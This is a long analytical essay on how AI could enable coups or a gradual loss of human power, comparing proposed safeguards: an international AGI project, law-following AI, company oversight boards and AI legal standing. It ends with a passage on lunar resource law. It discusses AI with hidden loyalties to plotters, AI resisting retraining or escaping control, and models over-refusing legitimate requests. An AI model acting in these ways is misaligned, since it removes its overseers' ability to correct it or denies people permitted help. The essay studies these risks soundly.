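A few people, such as a company's leaders or the officials who control its AI project, might instead briefly have exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at strategy, hacking or weapons design. This is most likely during an intelligence explosion, when the company's internal systems could be well ahead of anything it sells.

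Legislators and journalists have the best chance of stopping the open replacement of staff, because they can see it happening, but they may never notice a hidden loyalty. Constitutions are also poorly suited to stopping the other two routes, because they mostly limit governments, and an AI company's chief executive does not hold public office. *The Enlightened Absolutists* distinguishes a company that becomes a dictator from a government that does, but one can turn into the other if the government runs on the company's systems.

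All three routes require AI that reliably does what the plotters want. A leader who can't be sure of that takes a large risk by dismissing the human guards.

### A thousand people or a thousand copies

Suppose an unlawful order needs 1,000 people, and each of them independently complies with a probability of 99%. The chance that they all comply is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 4 in 100,000. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of one AI system do the job. They have all had the same training and will respond to the same order in much the same way, so a single disposition decides the matter. If there is a 99% chance that the system complies, there is about a 99% chance that the order succeeds.

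The figure for people is far too low for real coups, which seldom need everyone to obey. If the order still works with 20 of the 1,000 missing, its chance of success rises to more than 99.8%. Obedience and refusal can also spread, because a soldier who expects the rest of the unit to fire may fire too, and one who sees others lower their weapons may lower theirs. A dataset by Powell and Thyne (2011) lists 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and almost exactly half succeeded.

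Plotters who rely on other people have to sound them out in advance, and anyone they approach may report them. If they relied on an AI system they controlled, they could test its response in private as often as they liked.

Using many copies of one system can also protect the public. If the developer has trained the system to refuse unlawful orders reliably, all 1,000 copies will refuse. Anthropic attempts this in its constitution for Claude, which instructs the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic could remove that protection by rewriting the document and retraining the model.

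Dividing the work among several AI suppliers would help less than one might hope. If the order needed the cooperation of five systems with independent dispositions, each would have to refuse about 87% of the time for the five together to be as strong a barrier as the 1,000 people in the first calculation. Systems trained on similar data by similar methods probably aren't independent.

### Losing control without a coup

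Constitutions might also fail without anyone plotting against them, through gradual disempowerment. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and co-authors for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people to take part.

Once AI is cheaper and better than human managers, a company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Wages shrink and governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies, so ministers listen more to those companies than to voters. AI also produces most of what people read and watch, which may include arguments for giving AI more authority. If an official insists that people review each AI-drafted law, the work slows down and rival countries that skip the review move ahead.

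Each change makes the others harder to reverse, even if elections continue on schedule. A government that wanted to protect jobs would have to act against its main source of revenue, and the voters who might demand that protection would get their news from AI.

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, is sceptical of gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough, he argues that the convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He reasons that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and that people can tax any wages AI systems do earn. He also argues that AI may produce most culture, but people with money would still choose what to consume.

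Davidson also can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control while truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

His point about income is persuasive for owners as a group. But many people own very little, and those who own more need a state to enforce their property rights. Formal rights can also become empty. British tax officials still work for "His Majesty", who has no say in how the government spends the money. (British kings lost their powers largely through civil war, revolution and the threat of more, however, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift.)

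Davidson accepts that the process could leave most people powerless and a small elite in control, without anyone in that elite planning it. For a constitution, this is nearly as bad as the original story, because citizens who have lost all their influence gain little if some shareholders keep theirs.

Davidson also suggests leaving most of the work for later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. That is a fair reason to work on coups first, but it is weaker if people stop wanting to respond, as they do in the strongest version of the story he could construct. About 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. People learn to treat warnings as attacks on their status, and the minority who listen to warnings slowly lose ground. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

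Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these stories include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their influence are likely to organise, strike and vote. They may even react before the harm arrives, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, whether or not the AI ever arrives.

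This makes a smooth loss of power less likely, but conflict can damage constitutions. A frightened public might welcome emergency rule, and by Rozenshtein's count the American presidency already operates under more than 40 continuing national emergencies.

### Governors whom nobody can follow

In all these scenarios, somebody might notice the problem and object. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what happens if the governed cannot understand their governors well enough to do so. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that the two have comparable minds, an assumption nobody stated because it had always held. Citizens need this comparability to follow the reasons for a decision, judge its results and recognise an abuse of power.

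Rost examines a deliberately favourable hypothetical case. A superhuman AI has a limited public task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and at least tries to do it. Human institutions can override or dissolve the AI, and must renew its authority at regular intervals. Rost assesses the AI on six dimensions, after applying each one to an existing institution.

| Dimension | What it requires | Existing comparison | Type of failure |
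|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Secret software that advised judges on sentencing in Wisconsin | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | The institution must explain itself and can face penalties | Central banks | Contingent |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, whose terms ended after six months | Contingent |
| Non-domination | People can contest its power, even if it is benevolent | The European Commission | Needs new theory |
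| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Needs better design |
| Resilience | The rest of government can survive its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Needs better design |

A contingent failure depends on the present limits of technology, so better tools for reading an AI's reasoning might remove it. Better institutions, such as independent judges who enforce the limits of the AI's task, could fix a design failure. Rost thinks the remaining failures require new ideas about what makes government legitimate.

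The most useful part of the paper explains how these checks fail together. A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. To use invented numbers, if three independent checks each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together in 1 case in 1,000. If they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge what the institution is doing, they may all fail together in 100 cases in 1,000.

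The classification is less convincing. Rost attributes the failures of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination to the same cause, yet calls the accountability failure contingent and says the other two need new theory. Rost concedes that "contingent" may understate the problem. Rost also suggests countering domination with several AI systems that check one another, which is a design remedy and not new theory.

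Rost acknowledges that legitimacy need not fail if the AI's reasoning is merely hidden, rather than beyond human understanding. But Rost expects it to be beyond understanding, because an AI that could reason only in ways people can follow would lose its advantage. Yet people can often check an answer they could never have found, such as the solution to a hard puzzle. An AI might similarly discover a better tax system and then defend it in terms voters understand. This works less well for decisions whose results take decades to appear, or if the AI can influence the statistics people use to judge it.

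The imaginary case also has only one superhuman system. A legislature with a comparable AI would be much better able to oversee it, provided the legislature could trust its own AI. A gap in AI capability could matter well before any AI holds public office, because a president whose AI staff is far better than anything Congress has would be almost as hard to oversee as an AI in office.

### Why institutions might adapt

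Earlier technologies also strengthened rulers. Lincoln used the telegraph to command armies from Washington, and later presidents used radio and television to speak to voters directly. American courts and elections survived these changes, and sometimes regained influence they had lost. After Watergate, Congress's Church Committee investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies, which led to real limits on surveillance. Rozenshtein cites this example, though he believes AI will change the presidency far more than earlier inventions did.

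Governments are also slow to adopt software. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet transformed the executive branch. A federal inventory in April listed 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. These totals don't show how many officials AI has replaced, because a tool that summarises letters counts the same as one that decides benefit claims.

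Power in the United States is also widely spread. States and counties run elections, and policing is divided among roughly 18,000 agencies, so a president with a perfectly loyal federal workforce would still not control most of the police. That protection would be much weaker if these agencies all bought the same AI model. Courts and Congress can use AI as well. O'Keefe and colleagues want research on tools that would help both keep up with the executive, but expect the executive to gain most by default because it can act as a single body and has more tasks to automate.

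A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has already tested whether suppliers and courts can act as checks. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers.

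A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). That ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. In April the appeals panel had weighed one company's finances against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, and sided with the government (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

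Anthropic's refusal and one court's ruling against the Pentagon are more resistance than a president would meet from perfectly obedient AI. But the refusal denies the Pentagon only Anthropic's product. If a competitor accepts the Pentagon's terms, the military can still do what Anthropic objected to, so competition between suppliers restrains a government only if enough of them refuse the same things.

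Past recoveries also relied on the people AI would replace. Leaks from inside the government helped expose Watergate and the intelligence abuses reported after it. Recoveries took time as well. The first prisoners arrived at Guantánamo Bay in January 2002, and the Supreme Court did not confirm their constitutional right to challenge their detention until June 2008. If AI compresses a century of technical progress into a decade, the same delay would span more than 60 years of that progress.

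## What constitutional designs have been proposed?

Proposals for constraining a government that runs on AI fall into four groups. The first would put several countries in charge of building superintelligence. The second would limit what a government may do with AI, the third would train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and the fourth would give outsiders power over the companies that write the systems' rules. Most exist only as drafts or research agendas. Training AI systems to refuse is the most direct protection, but it lasts only until somebody with bad intentions retrains or replaces them.

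If a head of government ordered AI-run police to detain members of the legislature, the proposals would differ on who could refuse, who would find out, and who could enforce a court ruling against the order.

South Korea came close to the human version of this on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Of its 300 members, 190 got into the chamber and voted to end martial law, which required him to lift it. In Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Stefan Torges writes that several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. In the test case, the police have no human commanders or officers who could refuse orders.

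### A satellite network as a model for superintelligence

In 1964 the United States and a small group of allies founded Intelsat, which built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project. They claim only that this is a promising way to run such a project, not that having one is a good idea.

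Members invested money and received votes according to how much they used the network. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% beyond the American votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so with their support the United States could eventually get past a European veto on these decisions, but it still needed allies. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

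These rules were temporary because the United States had promised to renegotiate them later in return for a quick deal on favourable terms. Talks on the definitive agreements began in 1969, and the new rules took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management to Intelsat from COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade, then lost business to domestic and regional satellites and to fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

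The bargain suited both sides partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Americans controlled the early technical choices, which they cared about most, and the Europeans could expect a stronger position at the next negotiation. An intelligence explosion might instead greatly widen the leading country's lead by the time the talks began. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States would then be less willing to make this trade.

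Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a detailed proposal with a draft treaty. Its author calls it work in progress and does not plan to take it further. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban large training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23%.

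Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its specification, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. One suggested limit is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

The United States might be able to meet the two-thirds voting requirement alone, because companies may buy shares but get no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. Only the other condition, that at least six of the nine founders agree, would then stop it from taking every major decision alone, and the draft treaty text omits that condition.

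The author argues that a coalition of democratic leaders is safer than a single one because few of them want to become dictators. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the nine leaders had a one in ten chance of wanting unchecked power, and their ambitions were independent, the chance that at least six of them did would be about 1 in 16,000. But the founders might agree to something dangerous because they fear the United States or depend on it, even if none of them wants to be a dictator.

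In the test case, the project would help most before anyone gave the order. An American president who wanted personally loyal police AI would have to get foreign governments to agree to it at the design stage. If those governments insisted on a model that refuses to detain legislators, the police might have no other model to use.

After deployment, the project would have less influence. Other governments would probably learn about the detentions from the news. Leaders of all the founding countries could use kill switches in the project's data centres to shut down the police system if it ran there. But half of those data centres would be in the United States, where a president could send guards to disconnect the switches first. Using the switches might also stop hospitals and payment systems that relied on the same machines. A smaller member that detained its legislators would be easier to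 punish, because the others could cut off its supply of chips and AI services.

MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anything could enforce the rules against a member with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for that member to dominate all the others.

### Institutions that expire unless renewed

MacAskill wants any major new institution of this kind to be explicitly temporary. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he suggests reauthorization clauses, which require members to renew an institution after a set period. Supporters would then need enough votes to keep the institution, instead of critics needing enough votes to abolish it.

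MacAskill offers Intelsat as an illustration, but its early rules had no fixed expiry date. They required members to negotiate new agreements and stayed in force until those agreements replaced them in 1973. The draft AGI treaty similarly calls for definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Its temporary rules would therefore cover the first years of AGI, when control matters most.

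England offers a closer precedent for the test case. From 1689, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to keep a standing army in peacetime, and Parliament renewed the legal basis for army discipline roughly once a year. A king who dismissed Parliament would eventually have soldiers he could neither pay nor lawfully discipline. The US Constitution similarly forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Machines don't need to be paid, so an AI police force could keep working after the law behind it lapsed. An expiry date would have to be built into the technology as well, for instance through a digital licence that shuts the system down unless the legislature renews it.

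This would not stop a detention order in the middle of the term. A president could also detain the opposition and ask the remaining members to renew the licence. When an international project expires, each country keeps whatever is on its own territory, so the country with the most data centres might be happy to let the project lapse.

Legislatures also tend to renew laws that are due to expire. Congress extended Section 702, a surveillance law, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, though the deadlines gave critics some influence over its terms.

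### Limits on government use of AI

Torges starts with the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement, where governments already face the fewest checks. He considers the danger about as important as misaligned AI, though far fewer people work on it. In the United States, only a Department of Defense directive governs autonomous weapons, and an administration could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI.

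Torges wants Congress to write limits into law. A statute could cap the force any one person may command, require several people to authorise an operation, or require geofencing, which stops machines from operating outside a set area. Congress passes fewer bills than it used to, but it has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and he thinks these are the easiest place to add such rules.

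A cap on command would bring human refusal back into the test case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one officer may control at most 50 police machines, and that detaining a legislator takes two. Detaining all 300 members of a chamber would then take 600 machines and 12 officers. If each officer complies with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 comply is

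0.7¹² ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4%. But a plot might not need the whole chamber. Ending martial law in South Korea takes the votes of 151 members, so a president could prevent it by detaining 150. That takes six officers, and the chance that all of them comply is about 12%. A president who could choose the officers would do better still.

Torges proposes that agencies log everything their AI systems do and keep the logs as federal records, so that other branches of government can see how the systems are used. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a court that can handle secrets. He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and more auditors for the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress. He points out that AI systems should in principle be much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning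 and leave records that other AI systems can search. Companies often can't do this monitoring for the government because their contracts forbid them to keep any data.

In the test case, the police might already be detaining the members of a congressional committee when a warning reaches them. A court would be a safer recipient if a judge were on call with the power to halt the operation within minutes. Torges doesn't give the overseers such a power, and without it the logs would mostly serve as evidence at a later trial.

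Congress could also vote on such a force before it was created. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that the executive should need congressional approval for major uses of AI, because nobody can write rules in advance for every situation. Legislators would presumably scrutinize a police force more closely if it could detain them. But a Congress controlled by the president's party might approve the force anyway, especially if it would threaten the opposition first.

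Torges also wants specifications for the AI models that governments use, which would at minimum forbid the models from helping anyone overthrow the civilian government. It is hard to write one that blocks a coup without also blocking ordinary police work. His other ideas include a public tracker of how agencies use AI and a coalition of AI researchers who would refuse to work on certain uses. He favours safeguards that barely slow adoption, because a democracy also has to survive competition from abroad. He has not yet worked out how a whole constitution should work if voting, debate and judicial review must run at machine speed.

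### AI that follows the law

Another approach would build the check into the police system. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They call systems that would break the law for their superiors "AI henchmen". They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to design agents that rigorously obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

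Earlier scholars mostly imagined that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code. Language models can instead read statutes and court decisions as lawyers do, look up recent changes and ask a human lawyer about hard cases. In 2022, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams, but by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports these results and the debates of more than 40 scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025.

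Few participants disputed that the threat of punishment would restrain government AI less than it restrains officials. Officials are already hard to punish because the law often gives them immunity, the government may pay their damages, and a president can pardon them. The prospect of a trial would not deter an AI system at all, so the system would have to refuse before the harm is done.

How well this works in the test case depends on the country. South Korea's constitution forbids the arrest of legislators during a session without the Assembly's consent, unless the police catch them committing a crime. A system that followed the law would therefore refuse a general order to detain them. The US Constitution also protects members of Congress from arrest during sessions, except for "Treason, Felony and Breach of the Peace", which the Supreme Court has read to cover all crimes. A president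 could accuse the members of treason and produce evidence, some of it perhaps fabricated. The AI would then have to judge the evidence as well as the law.

One method is for the AI to estimate how likely a court would be to find an order illegal, and to refuse if that probability exceeds a threshold set by the developer. American police make roughly seven million arrests a year, so a cautious system that wrongly refused 1% of lawful arrests would refuse about 70,000. Politicians would soon demand a more obedient model. It would be better to apply such a cautious threshold to only a few kinds of order, including the arrest of legislators, judges and candidates.

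Law-following AI would also change who can enforce a ruling. American federal judges rely on marshals who belong to the Justice Department, and a president could tell the marshals to ignore the court. If the AI police system treated court rulings as binding, it would release the legislators when a judge ordered it to. Only this design gives the court an enforcer inside the force that detained them.

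However, a law-following AI can still help build AI that breaks the law. In an example from Forethought's *The importance of AI character*, a general planning a coup tells an AI to make a new regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. A law-following AI complies because no rule forbids it to build such systems. An AI trained to be a good citizen recognises the plot, refuses and reports him. A head of government could similarly order a new police force while leaving the existing one unchanged. A law against building AI that breaks the law could prevent this, but it would have to be in place before the plot began.

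Following the law could also mean helping whoever controls the law. Suppose the government issues a decree against sheltering the wanted legislators, and a citizen asks a chatbot how to hide one. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* tested 18 models on 1,290 questions about evading rules and collected more than 23,000 responses. The rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and some cases involved persecution by a state. The models overwhelmingly refused to help people get around the rules, though they often suggested official channels. This is a reason to teach models which authorities are legitimate, as well as what the rules are.

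### Is an AI that refuses an unelected power?

Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, examines situations in which the things people want from an AI conflict. They want it to follow instructions, obey the law, avoid catastrophic harm, avoid concentrating power and accept retraining. In one case, a General Rennick commands an armoured corps of autonomous vehicles, drones and robots through an AI system that can direct them all without human help. Davidson argues that once AI can replace the soldiers and carry out a coup, people cannot keep treating it as a tool like a gun, which fires at whomever its owner points it at, lawfully or not.

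In the detention case, the hardest conflict is between refusing the order and accepting retraining. If the police AI refuses, the head of government can order technicians to retrain it. It might then be obedient within days, and its refusal would only have delayed the detentions. If the AI resists retraining, it might save the legislature, but nobody could correct it if it had misread the law or had bad goals.

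An AI that refuses orders can look like an unelected power. Soldiers who refuse orders are unelected too, but each decides only for himself and may have to justify the refusal to a court martial. A single model running the whole police force would decide for every unit at once, and employees of a private company would have chosen how it behaves. If it refused to arrest legislators who really had joined an armed uprising, voters would have no way to remove it.

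O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that elected legislatures make the law. An AI that refuses to break the law applies the legislature's decisions, while one that acts on its own moral principles applies its developer's. Unlike morality, the law also has official sources, and courts to settle disputes about its meaning. But laws need interpretation. The workshop asked whether an AI should follow a law's literal text or its purpose, and the developer's choice could affect millions of decisions. People also dislike perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as speed limits. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes that AI developers borrow the law's principles and methods as well as its rules. This might make these choices less arbitrary, but developers would still have to make them.

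What the AI does after it refuses also matters. If it leaves the legislators alone, the head of government can still go to court or send human officers. If it reports the order, it gives the decision to somebody else. If it arrests the head of government, it has seized power itself, however good its reasons. Limiting the police AI to refusing and reporting, with a duty to obey a court that overrules it, would answer much of the objection. But this gives more power to the judges and to whoever controls the channel through which the AI learns of their rulings.

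### Control over the companies and their specifications

AI companies currently write these instructions. In August 2026, Frazier presented a research agenda for a working group that wants a public process instead. The group includes the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the constitutional scholar Richard Albert. Its agenda has four strands: which values models should have, who has the authority to choose them, how to build them into models and test for them, and what should happen when a model departs from them. The group deliberately left the questions under each strand blank and invited other scholars to supply them.

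The public might not need to choose a single set of values. It could set outer limits and let models differ within them, or decide only how to resolve disagreements and hold developers to whatever they disclose. The outer limits matter most for the test case. Voters might never agree on how an AI should discuss abortion, but most would probably agree that it must not lock up legislators. A citizens' assembly could approve that rule in advance. The agenda does not yet cover what would give the assembly's decision authority over a private company, or who would check a model on a secret police network.

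*The Enlightened Absolutists* argues for a constitution that binds an AI company rather than its product. It draws a comparison with Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left nothing that obliged his successors to uphold them. A company's stated values could disappear just as easily after a change of leadership or a takeover. The essay therefore proposes rules that divide power, give the people involved reasons to comply and survive changes of personnel.

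The author distinguishes three kinds of AI dictatorship. A company could become too powerful for anyone to regulate, a government could use AI to make opposition impossible, or an AI system could pursue its own goals and escape control. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one can make another worse. If the government takes over a company to stop it from becoming a dictator, the government gains control of the company's AI. If developers train AI to resist a tyrannical government, that AI may also be harder to shut down.

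As a first step, the essay proposes an outside board of five to seven people whose only task is to prevent these outcomes. A contract would give them access to Anthropic's safety tests, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay a release for 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. At a minimum, it could warn the public. An independent trust or an insurer with audit rights could enforce the arrangement, provided the company could not dismiss the enforcer. A company worried about falling behind could promise to accept outside review once its rivals did.

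Such a board could have delayed the sale of the police model, but it could do little about the detention order. By then the model would be running on government machines, and the company and the board might be unable to see how the police were using it. A ruling that the company had broken its contract would not free anyone already detained.

A government can also retaliate against a company that insists on limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. According to AI Law Wiki's *News March 26 2026* (2026), a federal judge blocked the government-wide ban on 26 March, four weeks after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Four weeks is quick for a court, but it would be much too slow to help legislators who had been detained.

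### Who may contract, own or vote?

If AI systems police a country and refuse orders on legal grounds, people may ask whether the systems are members of its constitutional order or only tools. In O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's version, AI agents would have legal duties but no rights. Several participants at the Cambridge workshop doubted that this would work. To decide fairly whether a police AI had broken the law, a court might have to let it have a lawyer, raise a defence and appeal. Others worried that putting AI on trial would distract attention from its developers.

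MacAskill expects AI systems to soon get the right to make contracts, simply because it is convenient for business, as it is with corporations. Property rights could follow, since few people would sign a contract with a party that had no money to pay damages. Some scholars at the workshop favoured property rights because a misaligned AI that can earn and keep money may gain more from trading with people than from fighting them.

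Property could still give AI systems great power over time. At 5% growth a year, $1 million becomes about $130 million in a century, and an AI owner would never die and leave its estate to be divided among heirs. Voting rights would be a much bigger step. If every copy had a vote, a company could win an election in a country of 50 million voters by running 50 million and one copies. If each model had one vote instead, companies could gain votes by releasing more models. Corporations make contracts and own property without voting, so a legislature can grant AI systems contract and property rights without giving them the vote.

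*The Enlightened Absolutists* notes that Anthropic gives its model Claude elaborate responsibilities but no voice in how the company governs it, which makes it "a subject, not a citizen". A narrow right to be heard in court might matter in the test case, because a police AI that had refused to detain legislators could ask a judge to delay its retraining. A misaligned AI could use the same right to avoid correction, so the judge would need evidence independent of the AI's own account.

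### How the designs compare

| Design | Threat addressed | Enforcement | Ease of revision | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | One country controls superintelligence | Votes, kill switches, trade sanctions | Two thirds of votes, with new terms due within five years of AGI | Draft treaty that its author has set aside |
| Reauthorization clauses | Temporary powers become permanent | Whoever votes on renewal | Easy, at each deadline | Common in ordinary law, untried for AGI |
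| Limits on government use | Leaders use AI against opponents | Courts, Congress, auditors | Ordinary legislation | List of policy ideas |
| Law-following AI | Unlawful orders | The AI's refusal, backed by courts | Follows changes in the law, but retraining can remove it | Legal theory, with some use by AI companies |
| Public control of specifications | A few employees choose AI's values | Undecided | Undecided | Research agenda |
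| Outside board for a company | A company escapes all control | Contract with an independent enforcer | Needs consent from outside the company | Proposal in an essay |
| Legal standing for AI | Unfair trials of AI, or conflict with it | Courts | Probably hard to withdraw | Debate among scholars |

Most of these designs could support the others. A law-following police AI is the only one likely to stop the detentions in time, but it needs protection from retraining. The proposal for an Intelsat for AGI would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), give each founding member a part, and require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them. A single country could adapt this method by giving parts to the executive, the legislature and the highest court, and requiring any two of them to agree to a change. A head of government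 would then have to persuade the highest court or the legislature before altering the police AI.

The proposal's author is unsure whether this is technically feasible, and the police would still need working copies of the model, which somebody might steal or alter. Urgent repairs would also take longer. A head of government who could not change the police AI could buy another one, so purchases would need the same two-part approval.

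## Who may take resources in space, and could the first to arrive exclude others?

International law lets every country use space and forbids any country from owning it, but leaves open who owns the resources a miner extracts there. If AI made it possible to build industry in space from local materials, whoever started first could gain a very long lead. Excluding everyone else completely would be much harder, because it would take weapons that could keep shooting down rivals' rockets for years.

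### A mine in a lunar crater

Suppose an American company lands machines in a crater near the Moon's south pole and mines the ice on its floor, where the Sun never shines. Astronauts could drink the water, and electricity can split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023) gives the ice an estimated value of $10 million per cubic metre. Carrying the same volume of water from Earth even into low orbit costs more than $1 million, or $1,000 a kilogram. These prices depend on the cost of rockets, so if launches became ten times cheaper, lunar ice would probably be worth far less too.

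The company's right to dig comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I makes the Moon "free for exploration and use by all States" and guarantees free access to every part of it. Article II forbids "national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means, so the United States can't annex the crater, however long the company works there. On the usual reading, the company can't own the crater either, because a private title needs a government to recognise it, and the treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

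The treaty does not mention extracted ice. Supporters of mining compare it to fish from the high seas, which belong to whoever catches them although nobody owns the sea. Critics reply that taking the ice is appropriation by use. Fish also breed, whereas the ice in a lunar crater built up over a very long time and will not come back.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is stricter. Article 11 calls the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and rules out ownership of resources that are still in place. It also commits the parties to set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly, with special attention to developing countries and to those that contributed to exploration. A company from a country that is party to the agreement could argue that ice in its tanks is no longer "in place", but it would have to expect to give up a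 share under the future regime.

The United States never joined the Moon Agreement, so American companies don't have to follow it. Russia and China didn't join either. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which Congress passed in 2015, allows American citizens to own, transport, use and sell the space resources they recover. It also disclaims any American sovereignty over the places those resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

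The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States launched with seven partners in 2020, extend this view to other countries. Signatories affirm that extracting resources does not "inherently" amount to national appropriation. They also accept safety zones, which are areas a country announces where its activities and those of others could interfere. Others are supposed to coordinate with that country before entering. The zone should be temporary and no larger than the activity requires, and the country must respect the treaty's guarantee of free access.

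| Text | Countries | May the company keep the ice? | May it keep others away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 116 | Unclear | No, though others must avoid harmful interference |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | 17 | Not while it is in the ground, and a future regime would set the terms | No |
| US law (2015) | United States only | Yes | It gets no right to the site |
| Artemis Accords (2020) | About 60 | Yes | Partly, through a temporary safety zone |

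The first total comes from the Secure World Foundation (2025). Membership of the Moon Agreement fell when Saudi Arabia, which had signed the Artemis Accords in 2022, left the Agreement in January 2024. About 60 countries had signed the Accords by early 2026, but Russia and China had not.

The safety zone could matter more than legal title. Landing rockets throw dust a long way, so suppose the company asks for a zone with a radius of two kilometres. It would cover 12.6 square kilometres, the whole of a crater four kilometres across. The zone lapses when the mining stops, but by then the company may have removed the ice, the only valuable thing in the crater, without ever owning the crater itself.

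*Race for the stars needs to have rules*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, feared China would reach the Moon's south pole first and "then say this is ours, stay out". China could keep others out without claiming the territory, by announcing a safety zone of its own, and the signatories of the Artemis Accords would find it awkward to object.

The United Nations working group on space resources is due to finish a set of recommended principles in 2027. It met again in Vienna in April 2026, according to UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026). The principles would not be binding, and the parent committee works by consensus, so any of its 104 members could block them. Eighteen of those members have not joined the Outer Space Treaty. Progress is also slow. On the morning of the group's first meeting, delegates had the definition of outer space on their agenda,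 which they have discussed since the 1960s, according to *Outer Space*, a United Nations transcript of the April session. There is more agreement on modest steps. The Czech delegation, for example, supported sharing information about lunar operations, according to another United Nations transcript.

Countries and companies are already settling part of the question in practice. Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx missions brought back asteroid samples, both countries treated the material as their own, and hardly anyone complained. Two start-ups, AstroForge and Karman+, have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. Jordan Stone, who is setting up a space governance organisation, lists these precedents in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* and adds that nobody has objected to spacecraft collecting sunlight near the Sun. Each step towards a vast private energy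 industry in space therefore has a legal precedent, although the samples were far too small to show how governments would react to large-scale mining.

### Would a clearer rule stop a grab?

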